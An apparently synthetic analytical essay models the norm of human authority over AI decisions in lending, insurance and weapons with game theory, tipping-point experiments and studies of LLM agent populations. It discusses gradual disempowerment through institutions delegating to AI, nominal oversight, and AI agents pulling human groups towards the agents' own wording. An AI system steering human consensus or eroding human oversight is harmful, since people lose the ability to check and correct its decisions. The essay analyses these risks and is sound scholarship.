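# Human authority over AI as a coordination convention or a costly restraint norm

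## The human-authority norm and the games that describe it

The human-authority norm is the shared expectation that a human, not an AI system, makes consequential decisions or can reject them. Banks, welfare offices and armed forces work under some version of it, and some legislatures have written it into law. AI systems can now make many of these decisions faster and more cheaply than people can, so each institution can either keep real human authority over a decision or delegate the decision to an AI system.

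Some forecasters expect the norm to collapse suddenly, based on tipping models in which a custom holds for years and then gives way quickly once enough people have dropped it. Those models assume people gain by doing what others do, as drivers gain by keeping to the same side of the road. Human authority over AI may not work like that. A bank that replaces its loan officers with AI might save the same money whether or not its rivals keep theirs. The norm would then be more like a fishing quota, which every crew would like to exceed however much the others catch. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has exact terms for this difference.

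### What the norm asks of a bank and of an army

Suppose a consumer applies for a loan and a computer uses her records to calculate a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. The bank keeps human authority if a loan officer reads her file, considers what the score leaves out, and can approve the loan despite a bad score. If the officer signs whatever the score implies, the bank has delegated the decision, and the signature is only nominal oversight, in which a human formally approves decisions but does not in practice examine or change them.

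The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on an arrangement of this sort in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The court had to decide whether the article covers a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, when a bank makes the formal decision. It relied on the German court's account of the facts, summarised by Verfassungsblog (2023), that lenders draw "strongly" on the score and that a poor one leads to refusal "in almost all cases". On those facts, the CJEU held that the score itself was the decision. A case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, reports the court's further reason that treating scoring as mere preparation would have exempted it from the article's safeguards even though it determined the outcome for the applicant.

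The judges examined the pattern of outcomes rather than relying on the officer's signature. That seems right, although agreement between the officer and the score proves little by itself, since a careful officer may agree with an accurate score nineteen times in twenty. Unlike an officer who approves scores automatically, she examines the file and would change the result if she found a reason to.

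The EU's newer consumer credit directive contains a weaker form of the norm. According to the European Parliament's summary, consumers should have the right to obtain human intervention from the lender whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. If a borrower never uses that right, the automated assessment may be the only one.

A military strike is harder to classify because it involves separate decisions to send a weapon into an area, pick a target and fire. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means judgment about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that manual control is not necessary. A human therefore does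 not have to approve each shot, though many readers think the directive requires it. US policy also does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.
- With a human on the loop, the operator can watch the weapon and halt an engagement.
- With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

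If the consequential decision is the attack on a particular target, an army keeps human authority when a human is in the loop. It also does so when a human is on the loop and has time to understand what is happening and stop it. When humans are out of the loop, the army has delegated that decision, even though a commander chose to launch the weapon. Someone who thinks the launch is the consequential decision would say the army kept human authority over the same weapon. Much of the dispute over "human control" is about which of these decisions matters.

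Keeping authority and delegating it can also differ little in practice. Armed forces field some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Delegating authority to those weapons would require a new instruction but no new engineering.

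Governments disagree about how firm the expectation should be. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to preserve human authority over lethal force. At the United Nations, American and Russian delegates got negotiators to remove a requirement from draft rules that a human verify an AI-selected target before an attack, according to a Washington Post account relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the states party to the relevant weapons convention agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

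Civilian agencies loosen their rules too. The US Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of benefits. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department has kept that ban, but a revised directive lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses, where law and government-wide policy allow. The word "solely" also leaves the loan officer's loophole open, since a signature from someone who never looks may satisfy the wording.

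### The argument from competition

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for expecting the norm to erode. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because institutions find machine alternatives more competitive. Once AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use, a company that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind companies that cede control, perhaps until it can no longer compete. States face the same pressure from rival states in defence, economic development and regulation, and those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

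That last step does not require anyone to change their mind. If firms that keep human authority go bankrupt, the share of firms that keep it falls even if every surviving manager sticks to her policy. Kulveit and colleagues also give reasons to expect the pressure to grow over time. Employers pay taxes on human labour and follow rules about it that have few equivalents for AI systems. Firms that expect automation stop training people, so their human alternative is worse later. In culture, people who avoid AI systems lose contact with others as more of social life passes through those systems, so here the gain from delegating does depend on what others do. For the state, Kulveit and colleagues describe an end point of nominal oversight on a national scale, where politicians formally decide while AI systems advise on the law, draft it and largely carry it out.

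This argument from incentives supplies a hypothesis about the structure of the game, that delegating to AI benefits firms and states in its own right. It does not measure what a particular bank or army gains by delegating today, and if AI decisions are worse than human ones, the incentive is not to delegate. The evidence on actual payoffs comes later, in the discussion of what organisations gain and lose by keeping humans in charge.

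### Four games for two institutions

Two institutions, A and B, each choose to keep or delegate. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

In a **coordination game**, each player does best by choosing what the others choose, so the game has more than one stable outcome.

| | B keeps | B delegates |
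|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A delegates** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps, A earns 1 by keeping and 0 by delegating. If B delegates, A earns more by delegating. Two insurers that must settle claims with each other might be in this position. A human adjuster has trouble working with an automated system that answers in milliseconds, and an automated system can't settle a claim with someone who wants to talk on the telephone. Both "everyone keeps" and "everyone delegates" are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing course alone.

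The philosopher David Lewis based his account of convention on such games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a Lewis convention as a regularity to which everyone conforms and expects others to conform. Everyone also prefers general conformity, given that all or all but one conform, and would equally prefer some rival regularity if the others followed that one instead. All of this must be common knowledge. Such a convention is arbitrary, because another would have worked, and it perpetuates itself, because nobody has a reason to be the only one to abandon it.

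In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each player gains by defecting (here, delegating) whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if all defect than if none do.

| | B keeps | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating earns A 3 instead of 2 if B keeps human authority, and 1 instead of 0 if B delegates. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each by keeping authority. This game is the closest to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, with the loss of human influence as the shared harm. Under these payoffs, a norm of keeping authority would be a costly restraint. It fails Lewis's test for a convention because each party would rather delegate while the other keeps authority.

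A **trust dilemma**, which game theorists usually call a stag hunt, differs only in that a player who delegates while the other keeps does not come out ahead.

| | B keeps | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice is now restraint if B shows restraint, and delegation if B does not. This trust dilemma is usually called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them hold their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. Both sides prefer mutual restraint and miss it only if one of them doubts the other. According to the Congressional Research Service, US defence officials have said that their country "may be compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. That sounds like the reasoning of a player in a trust dilemma, although a state in a prisoner's dilemma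 would have every reason to say the same thing.

The philosopher Seumas Miller used the stag hunt to argue against Lewis's definition of convention. Someone who hunts hares does not care whether others hunt hares too, so hare hunting is not a convention in Lewis's sense. Stag hunting then lacks the conventional alternative that Lewis's definition requires, so it is not a convention either. Miller thought this result was wrong. The looser meaning of "convention" avoids the problem because it requires only a regularity that people follow because others follow it and matching them serves their own interest. Mutual restraint in a trust dilemma meets this looser definition.

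The remaining view is that nothing of value is lost when machines decide. The game is then **deadlock**, in which each player gains by delegating no matter what the other does, and both are better off if both delegate than if neither does.

| | B keeps | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The US government defended this view in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, which argued that automated target identification and engagement can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. A lender could make a similar argument for replacing tired or prejudiced loan officers. Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma look the same to an observer because everyone delegates in both. They differ only in whether mutual restraint would have been better than mutual delegation, with payoffs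 of 2 against 1 in the dilemma and 1 against 2 in deadlock. People who disagree about which is better can watch the same institutions delegate and reach opposite conclusions about whether anything has gone wrong.

### The same choice with many institutions

Most institutions face a whole field of others, so let x be the share of actors who keep human authority, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). The payoffs are:

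Keeping pays bx + kx.

Delegating pays bx + g + k(1 − x) − sx.

Four quantities do the work.

- **b** is the shared benefit when everyone keeps. It might be public confidence in lending, or a lower risk that machines start a war by accident. Delegators enjoy it as well, which is why bx stands in both lines.
- **g** is the private gain from delegating, such as lower wages or faster decisions, and does not depend on what others do. It is negative where AI systems decide badly.
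- **k** is the benefit of matching others. A keeper collects it in proportion to the share who keep, a delegator in proportion to the share who delegate.
- **s** is the sanction on delegators when everyone else keeps: lost customers, fines, the contempt of colleagues. Those who keep impose it, so it shrinks as they become fewer and vanishes when none remain.

Separating k from s has some support in the philosophy of convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of Lewis object that he explained conformity by people's self-interest in matching what others do and overlooked a distinct mechanism, the penalties people impose on those who deviate.

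Subtract the first payoff from the second, and the result is D(x), the net gain from delegating rather than keeping when a share x of actors keep:

D(x) = g + k(1 − 2x) − sx

An actor who reconsiders will delegate if D(x) is positive and keep human authority if it is negative. The shared benefit cancels out of D(x) because she receives it whichever she chooses. For example, one bank among thousands cannot noticeably change public confidence in lending, so it has no private reason to keep its loan officers for the sake of that confidence, however much it values it.

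The tables for two institutions are special cases. Read x as the other institution's choice, 1 if it keeps and 0 if it delegates, and these values reproduce every number in them:

| Game | b | g | k | s | D(0) | D(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Deadlock | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

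Without matching or sanctions (k = s = 0), D(x) equals g whatever the others do. If b > g > 0, the actors are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains g by delegating, but once all have delegated, each has g instead of b. If g > b, they are in deadlock. In both cases x drifts down to zero at whatever pace actors reconsider, without crossing a critical point.

A tipping point is an unstable share of adopters, on either side of which behaviour moves away towards a different stable outcome. The model has one when D(0) is positive and D(1) is negative, that is, when delegating pays if everyone delegates and keeping pays if everyone keeps. In symbols, g + k must be above zero and k + s must exceed g. Setting D(x) to zero and solving gives its position:

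x* = (g + k)/(2k + s)

If g = 1, k = 2 and there are no sanctions, then D(x) = 3 − 4x and the tipping point x* is three quarters. When 80 per cent of actors keep the norm, D is −0.2, so those who reconsider choose to keep it and the share rises back towards 100 per cent. When 70 per cent keep it, D is +0.2 and the share falls to zero. Even a 70 per cent majority can't sustain the norm here, because the private gain from delegating raises the tipping point above one half. With sanctions alone (g = 1, k = 0, s = 2), the tipping point is one half, and the norm can collapse in the same way even though no actor cares about matching others for its own sake. The explanation of why a convention can flip abruptly comes from laboratory experiments in which psychologists and network scientists looked for such thresholds.

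The formula makes assumptions that don't fit real cases well. It treats all actors as alike, but a large bank and a village credit union will differ in g. Its payoffs are linear, so each departing keeper weakens the sanction by the same amount, whereas an actual regulator may enforce a rule fully until it stops enforcing it altogether. It assumes that punishers lose nothing by punishing. It also assumes many actors. With only five, each actor's restraint supplies a fifth of b, so if b = 2, an actor who delegates loses 0.4 of shared benefit, which is large relative to a private gain of 1. Frontier AI developers and great powers are few enough for this to matter.

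The actors must also be able to see who keeps to the norm. An institution whose oversight is only nominal counts as a delegator in x because it takes the private gain g, but it escapes the sanction if outsiders mistake its signatures for real review. The apparent share of keepers can then stay high while the true share falls.

Neither D(x) nor x* contains b, so how much everyone would lose if the norm failed does not directly affect whether it holds. A valuable norm can unravel because g exceeds k + s. A norm can also persist when everyone would earn more without it. With b = 1, g = 2, k = 0 and s = 3, each actor earns 1 while all keep and would earn 2 if all delegated, but nobody delegates first because a lone delegator would lose more to sanctions than it gained.

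## Why a convention can flip abruptly

Suppose the human-authority norm is purely a convention. Nobody punishes an institution for delegating, so s is zero, and the benefit of matching others, k, is larger than the private gain from delegating, g. An insurer in this position would save some wages by automating its claims desk, but it would lose more by dealing awkwardly with all the other insurers that still have people at theirs. The net gain from delegating is then

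D(x) = g + k(1 − 2x)

and the tipping point is x* = (g + k)/2k, which is one half plus g/2k.

### Two stable outcomes and an unstable mixture

Let g = 1 and k = 3, so that D(x) = 4 − 6x. The shared benefit b cancels out as before, so we can ignore it for now.

When every insurer initially keeps its human adjusters, each earns 3 from matching the others. An insurer that is the only one to delegate gains 1 privately but loses the 3 because it no longer matches anyone. That leaves it 2 worse off, so it has good reason to switch back.

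If every insurer delegates, each earns 1 + 3 = 4. If only one insurer then rehires its adjusters, it earns nothing, a loss of 4, so it too goes back to delegating.

There is also an equilibrium between these outcomes, in which two thirds of insurers keep human authority. A keeper earns two thirds of 3, which is 2. A delegator earns its private gain of 1 plus a third of 3, which is also 2. No insurer gains by switching, but a small disturbance is enough to upset the balance. If a few insurers delegate and the share of keepers slips to 66 per cent, a keeper earns 1.98 and a delegator 2.02, so a few more insurers switch. When half have delegated, a delegator earns 1 more than a keeper. When three quarters have, it earns 2.5 more. Each switch makes the next more profitable, so the change continues once it has begun. If the first few insurers had switched from delegating to keeping, the same process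 would have returned the industry to full human authority.

The norm therefore collapses once more than a third of insurers delegate. Below that point it recovers. If the share of delegators rises to 30 per cent and then falls back, observers may well conclude that the norm is robust, even though it would have collapsed at 35 per cent. The algebra gives the direction of change but not how fast it happens. If insurers review their claims systems only once a decade, even a collapse of this kind would take years.

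Both uniform outcomes count as conventions on Lewis's account, which doesn't require the two to be equally good. It also doesn't require anyone to agree to a convention. Lewis took that idea from David Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without any promise. The same article describes the economist Robert Sugden's proposal to add a stability test, which requires that an established convention can survive attempts by some people to start a different one. The tipping point measures how many such people it can survive.

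### Why the old norm does not come back

The private gain from delegating is unlikely to stay at 1 if AI systems keep getting cheaper and better. With k held at 3, the tipping point moves like this:

| Private gain g | Tipping point x* | Share of delegators at which the norm gives way |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | everyone |
| −1 | one third | two thirds |
| 0 | one half | one half |
| 1 | two thirds | one third |
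| 2 | five sixths | one sixth |
| 3 | 1 | any at all |

The number of institutions that keep human authority need not change as g rises from 0 towards 3, so counting them may not show how fragile the norm has become. At g = 2.9 every insurer may still employ adjusters, as they did when automation offered no saving, but the collapse would now start if just one in sixty delegated. At g = 3 the tipping point reaches 1 and the norm has no margin left.

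Suppose the systems then disappoint and g falls back to 1. Human authority does not return, because everyone now delegates and an insurer that rehired its adjusters alone would still lose 4. An insurer would gain from rehiring alone only if D(0) = g + 3 were negative. This requires g to fall below −3, which means the AI systems would have to be worse than human adjusters by more than the value of matching the rest of the industry. This is hysteresis, the failure of behaviour to return when the condition that changed it is reversed. For any g between −3 and 3, both outcomes are stable, and which one prevails depends on the industry's history.

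Insurers could also return to the norm together. At g = 1, two thirds of them would have to return at once, twice the share needed to destroy the norm. A law that bound all of them on the same day would achieve this, but an appeal to individual firms probably would not.

Matching can sustain a bad convention, just as sanctions can. If human authority brings no shared benefit (b = 0) and g = 1, each insurer earns 3 when all keep human authority and would earn 4 if all delegated. But the first insurer to delegate would drop from 3 to 1.

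### The naming experiment

For a long time the evidence for tipping points in conventions came from theory and qualitative accounts, because nobody can rerun a real society's history with a different number of dissenters. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, built small societies online. They recruited 194 people and assigned them at random to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired the members of a group at random and showed them a photograph of a face, the same one throughout, and each player typed a name for it. Each player gained ten cents if the two names matched and lost ten cents if they differed, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw what their partner had typed and then met another anonymous partner. Every group settled on a single name, even though players didn't know how large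 their group was and earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

At that point some players working for the researchers all began typing the same new name, and they continued in every round until the end. They formed a committed minority, people who stick to one behaviour whatever others do. Their share ranged from 15 to 35 per cent across the ten groups. In the five groups where it was below 25 per cent, only 6 per cent of the ordinary players, on average, were using the new name by the final round. In the other five, a majority adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra committed player made the difference.

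There were only ten groups, but the contrast between them is stark. It is puzzling that a quarter was enough, because the two names had the same payoff, so g was zero and the formula puts the tipping point at one half.

Centola and colleagues explain the abrupt change by how much players remember. In their simulation, a player uses whichever name she has met most often in her last M encounters. If M is 12 and a quarter of the group is committed to the new name, on average three of her last twelve partners will have used it, which is too few to make her switch. But about one time in seventy, at least seven of the twelve will have used it by chance, and she will switch. While she uses the new name, she exposes others to it and raises their chance of a similar run. If the committed share is 15 per cent, such a run occurs only about once in 1,500 times, and the few converts switch back before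 they can convert others. A longer memory makes these runs less likely, so the simulated threshold rises from about 24 per cent when players remember 12 encounters to 40 per cent when they remember 100. A memory of 9 to 13 encounters fitted the real players well and correctly predicted about 80 per cent of their choices.

An institutional norm is therefore more fragile where people judge what is normal from a handful of recent dealings. A claims manager who has dealt with automated counterparts in seven of her last twelve cases may conclude that the industry has switched to automation when three quarters of it has not. Reliable annual figures from an industry body would move the threshold back towards the one implied by the payoffs.

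The experiment's payoffs matter more for human authority than its 25 per cent figure does. Neither name cost a player more than the other, and the researchers chose new names that had often won in earlier experiments, such as "Mary", to put them on an equal footing with the established ones. A player could gain from the new name only by matching others who used it. A bank that can save money by dismissing its loan officers, by contrast, has a reason to do so whatever other banks do.

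Centola and colleagues also simulated unequal preferences. When players valued the new name twice as much as the old one, a committed minority of less than 10 per cent was enough to overturn the old name. This fits the table above, where a larger g lowers the number of delegators that the norm can survive. A committed minority could still succeed when players valued the old name twice as much. But in the simulations, as in the experiment, players benefited from a name only if their partner used it too, so neither applies to a norm that each actor would like to break whatever the others do.

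The 25 per cent threshold is also specific to the set-up, as Centola and colleagues stress. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms and conventions* (2024) reports estimates of the critical share from 3.5 to 40 per cent. Part of that spread may come from differences in how long researchers watch. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated a committed minority that moves among its neighbours while everyone else copies the local majority. In many versions the minority always won eventually, so they measured how long it took. The simulation used simple rules and no human subjects, but its results suggest that anyone who forecasts that a norm will hold until a quarter of actors defect should also state how many years the forecast covers.

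### When everyone would prefer to change

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a convention that, unlike the old name in the naming experiment, becomes worse than the alternative while people still follow it. They ran 54 groups with 1,020 students in total, 20 to a group except in one condition with smaller groups. In each period, players met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Blue paid everyone more at first, and every group settled on it. Players who failed to match their partner paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the group who had chosen the other colour, so the first to leave blue faced the largest penalty.

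Preferences then shifted. In each period, every player had some chance of switching to a higher reward for green, until eventually everyone would have been better off with green. The researchers told the players how this process worked, so nobody had to guess whether the others still liked blue.

Their threshold has the same form as the one derived above. The share of players who must leave before leaving pays for the rest is one half minus half the ratio of the benefit of change to the maximum penalty. With g for the benefit and k for the penalty, that is 1 − x*. The researchers varied it and ran six groups at each setting:

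| Condition | Share who must leave first | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players chose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

The researchers' simulations predicted that change was nearly certain for thresholds below 35 per cent and that its probability fell quickly to zero above that. The predictions were correct for 23 of these 24 groups. The closest fixed thresholds on either side were 30 and 43 per cent, so the figure of 35 comes largely from the simulations, but the probability clearly did drop. The same method also predicted the correct outcome for every group in the naming experiment.

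A threshold of 35 per cent corresponds to a private gain of three tenths of the matching benefit. In the simple model, identical actors who looked only at their current payoff would have stayed with blue until the gain equalled the full matching benefit. In the groups that abandoned blue, the students did so much sooner, because some were willing to go first at a loss. Those players tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conforming. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in the groups where the change succeeded. So when a growing private gain puts pressure on a convention, g = k looks like the latest point at which the convention can fall, and a few persistent early movers can end it well before then.

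Above the threshold, groups stayed where they were. According to the researchers' VoxEU article, the share of players choosing green in the baseline condition never exceeded a fifth, although by the later periods nearly all players would have preferred green. The researchers call this a conformity trap. Each player's choice was the best reply to what the others were doing. A convention can therefore persist after its followers stop wanting it, because each of them would lose by switching early.

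Players who could choose the penalty for deviating made the trap worse by raising it over time. The VoxEU article explains that people who still preferred blue set high penalties at the start, and that even those who had come to prefer green then raised theirs, to avoid the costly mismatches that everybody faces during a half-finished change.

The remaining 30 groups all had the difficult 43 per cent threshold, and the researchers tried five other ways to help them change, each in six groups. Five groups changed when players could express their preferred colour in a poll, and four did when the instructions described what people in other groups had come to prefer. (The VoxEU article reports ten successes in these twelve groups, one more than the working paper.) Rewarding the earliest and most persistent leavers worked in three groups, as did making the groups smaller. Instant information about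 what everyone was choosing worked in only one. It also reduced the number of attempts, apparently because players who tried to switch early saw at once that almost nobody had joined them.

The poll changed what people expected of each other, while the reward for green and the penalty for a mismatch stayed the same. If matching holds the human-authority norm in place, a survey in which most insurers said they would rather automate their claims desks could set off a shift away from it with no advance in the technology. Forecasters who track only the cost and accuracy of AI systems would then miss the cause.

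The experiment establishes that the ratio of private gain to matching benefit predicts which groups will flip. Someone could try to measure both the gain and the benefit in an actual industry. However, laboratory groups don't have regulators or shareholders, and the stakes were small, since the students earned only about 36 dollars each.

### Tipping among AI agents

Researchers have since run the naming game with AI agents in place of people. Each agent is a large language model that receives the rules and a record of its recent rounds, then chooses a name. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used groups of 24 agents in most of its runs, with single letters as the names. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The groups settled on a common letter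 without direction, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

The researchers then added committed agents that always gave a different letter. The share needed to overturn the established letter ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The 2 per cent was a single agent in a group of 48. With the model Llama 3.1, the group abandoned the weaker of two letters without any committed agents.

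Both letters earned the same reward, and agents with no history showed no clear preference between them. A preference for one letter appeared by the third interaction because of how the models reacted to particular sequences of success and failure. Testing the agents individually would not have revealed it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that interaction can amplify, create or override such preferences, and that the effect changes with group size, though not proportionally.

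In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured these differences for every pair of words in sets such as names of emotions. For each pair, they calculated how large a committed group would have to be to move the population from one word to the other. They used equations for very large populations and checked the results against simulated populations. In populations built on a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3 per cent could move everyone from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63 per cent. For a different pair, the figures were 21 and 29 per cent.

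In the insurers' case above, the two thresholds are one third and two thirds, and in that model they always add up to 100 per cent of the population. The DeepSeek pairs add up to only about 66 and 50 per cent. A likely reason is that these agents remembered only three rounds, so a brief run of bad luck could make them abandon either word.

Flint and colleagues also found that moving a group to a target word sometimes takes less total commitment if the group adopts a third word first. Fewer than one in ten of the possible two-step routes reduced the commitment needed, but some of those led to words that no committed group could have established directly. An army could conceivably follow a similar route, from operators who select every target, to operators who can only halt an attack, to no operator at all. The finding is weak evidence for this, because the words were of equal value, whereas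 the army's options differ in cost and risk.

These experiments show that tipping does not depend on anything peculiar to human psychology, since software that gets points for matching and has a short record of past rounds does it too. They provide very little evidence about how many people it takes to tip a human population. Ashery and colleagues state that they do not treat their agents as stand-ins for human participants, and a range of 2 to 67 per cent across a few models gives no basis for choosing one figure for people. Shymanski and colleagues cite recent assessments that language models behave inconsistently and with bias when researchers use them to simulate societies. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) also reports a difference between people and agents, in a route-choice game where people in all-human groups followed a tip about 51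 per cent of the time and GPT agents in all-agent groups about 3 per cent. Because that game rewards players for spreading out rather than for matching, it is evidence about how closely agents resemble people, not about tipping itself.

The agent experiments may matter more for what happens after institutions delegate. If insurers' systems settle claims with each other, referring hard cases to a human adjuster could become a convention among the systems. A few systems that never refer cases, or an update to a widely used model, might then overturn that convention even if every insurer's written policy stayed the same. None of these studies included referral to a human as an option, and because referral takes extra time, it would not be equivalent to its alternative the way two letters are.

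*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents affect agreement in groups of 24. Members described an abstract shape to each other in random pairs for 40 rounds, and the researchers scored how alike their final descriptions were. All-human groups scored 0.695. By comparison, the score was 8 per cent higher with three agents in the group, 23 per cent lower with eight and 14.5 per cent lower with twelve. With eighteen agents it recovered to 0.725, but the shared description was now the agents' list of triangles and squares rather than the rabbits and sitting figures people had seen. In groups with eight or more agents, people moved towards the agents' wording more than the agents moved towards theirs.

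People in the group with eighteen agents went along with the final description, even though they agreed with it less than people in the group with three agents did. In groups with fewer agents, people were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they took for an AI, but this resistance disappeared once agents made up three quarters of the group. That group had only six people, and the boundaries between these patterns depend on the model. With eight agents, the disruption went away when the researchers used a weaker model. The groups also began with no convention, so the results concern who shapes a new one and leave open how many agents it would take to displace a practice that people already follow.

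## What happens when delegating pays whatever others do

Insurers that settle claims with each other lose something when their practices stop matching. A bank that replaces its loan officers may have no such loss, because its borrowers never have to deal with another bank's lending desk. If nobody punishes the bank either, k and s are both zero, so D(x) is g and there is no tipping point. The first bank to drop the norm gains as much as the last, so delegation can spread without a minority of delegators forming first.

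If everyone would nonetheless be better off with the norm (b greater than g), the banks are in a many-player prisoner's dilemma, which psychologists call a social dilemma. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, added numbers to Garrett Hardin's story of herdsmen who share a pasture. Suppose the pasture feeds ten bulls to 1,000 pounds each, but an eleventh reduces every bull to 900. A herdsman with one bull who adds the eleventh then owns 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, while the whole herd weighs 100 pounds less. He gains 800 pounds even though he bears some of the damage himself, and one bank among thousands bears hardly any of the damage it causes.

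### A fast decline without a tipping point

The norm can still collapse quickly. The sign of g sets the direction of change, but the pace depends on how banks revise their policies.

Suppose that each bank now and then compares its results with those of another bank picked at random, and copies the other's policy with a probability proportional to how much more the other earns. Only a meeting between a keeper and a delegator can change anything, and such meetings occur in proportion to x(1 − x). The keeper always earns g less, so the share of keepers changes at the rate

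dx/dt = −gx(1 − x)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. The ratio of keepers to delegators, x/(1 − x), shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time. With g = 1 and one bank in a thousand delegating at the start, the norm declines like this:

| Time | Share of banks that keep human authority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 99.3% |
| 4 | 94.8% |
| 6 | 71.2% |
| 8 | 25.1% |
| 10 | 4.3% |

For the share of keepers to fall from 90 to 10 per cent, the ratio of keepers to delegators must drop from 9 to one ninth, a factor of 81. That takes ln(81)/g, or about 4.4/g units of time. The earlier fall from 99.9 to 90 per cent takes slightly longer, about 4.7/g, although the share drops by only about 10 percentage points. A chart of the decline therefore has a long plateau followed by a steep drop, much like a chart of a convention that has tipped. Here, though, delegating pays throughout, and the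 drop is steepest when half the banks have delegated because keepers and delegators meet most often then.

The norm can fall faster still if banks calculate instead of copying. Suppose they are all identical, and AI systems at first lose slightly more in bad loans than they save in wages, so that g is −0.1. Every bank keeps its loan officers. Then a supplier cuts its price, g rises to +0.1, and every bank delegates at its next review. If the reviews all fall in the same month, human authority over lending goes from universal to extinct within that month, even though no bank took any notice of what the others were doing. (Banks that differ in g would leave at different times, so the exit would be more gradual.)

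The starting share has no effect on where the banks end up, so neither of these declines is tipping. With g = 1 and k = 3, the insurers all return to human authority if 70 per cent of them keep it at the start, and all abandon it if only 60 per cent do. The banks all end up delegating from either starting point. Under imitation, starting at 99 per cent instead of 90 only delays the outcome by about 2.4/g units of time. The one technical exception is a start at which every bank keeps its officers, because imitators then have no delegator to copy and the norm lasts until one bank tries delegating.

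The banks show no hysteresis either. Identical banks switch back as soon as g falls below zero, whereas the insurers, after their convention collapsed, would not rehire adjusters one at a time until g had fallen below −3. Banks that imitate also recover, along the same curve in reverse. If g is 1 for ten units of time and then −1 for ten, the share of keepers falls from 99.9 per cent to 4.3 per cent and climbs back to 99.9 per cent. However, two units after the reversal only a quarter of banks would have loan officers, and an observer might mistake this slow recovery for a permanent loss.

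A bank may also fail to return because it has dismissed its loan officers and would have to recruit and train new ones. It may therefore wait until g is well below zero. This hysteresis does not depend on what other banks do, so a subsidy for rehiring could bring the banks back one at a time, whereas the insurers would have to return together.

### How cooperation decays in the laboratory

People who play such games for money usually cooperate a good deal at first, then less over repeated rounds. To find out why, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (published in the *American Economic Review* in 2010), ran a public-goods game with 140 students in Zurich. In such a game, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits the whole group.

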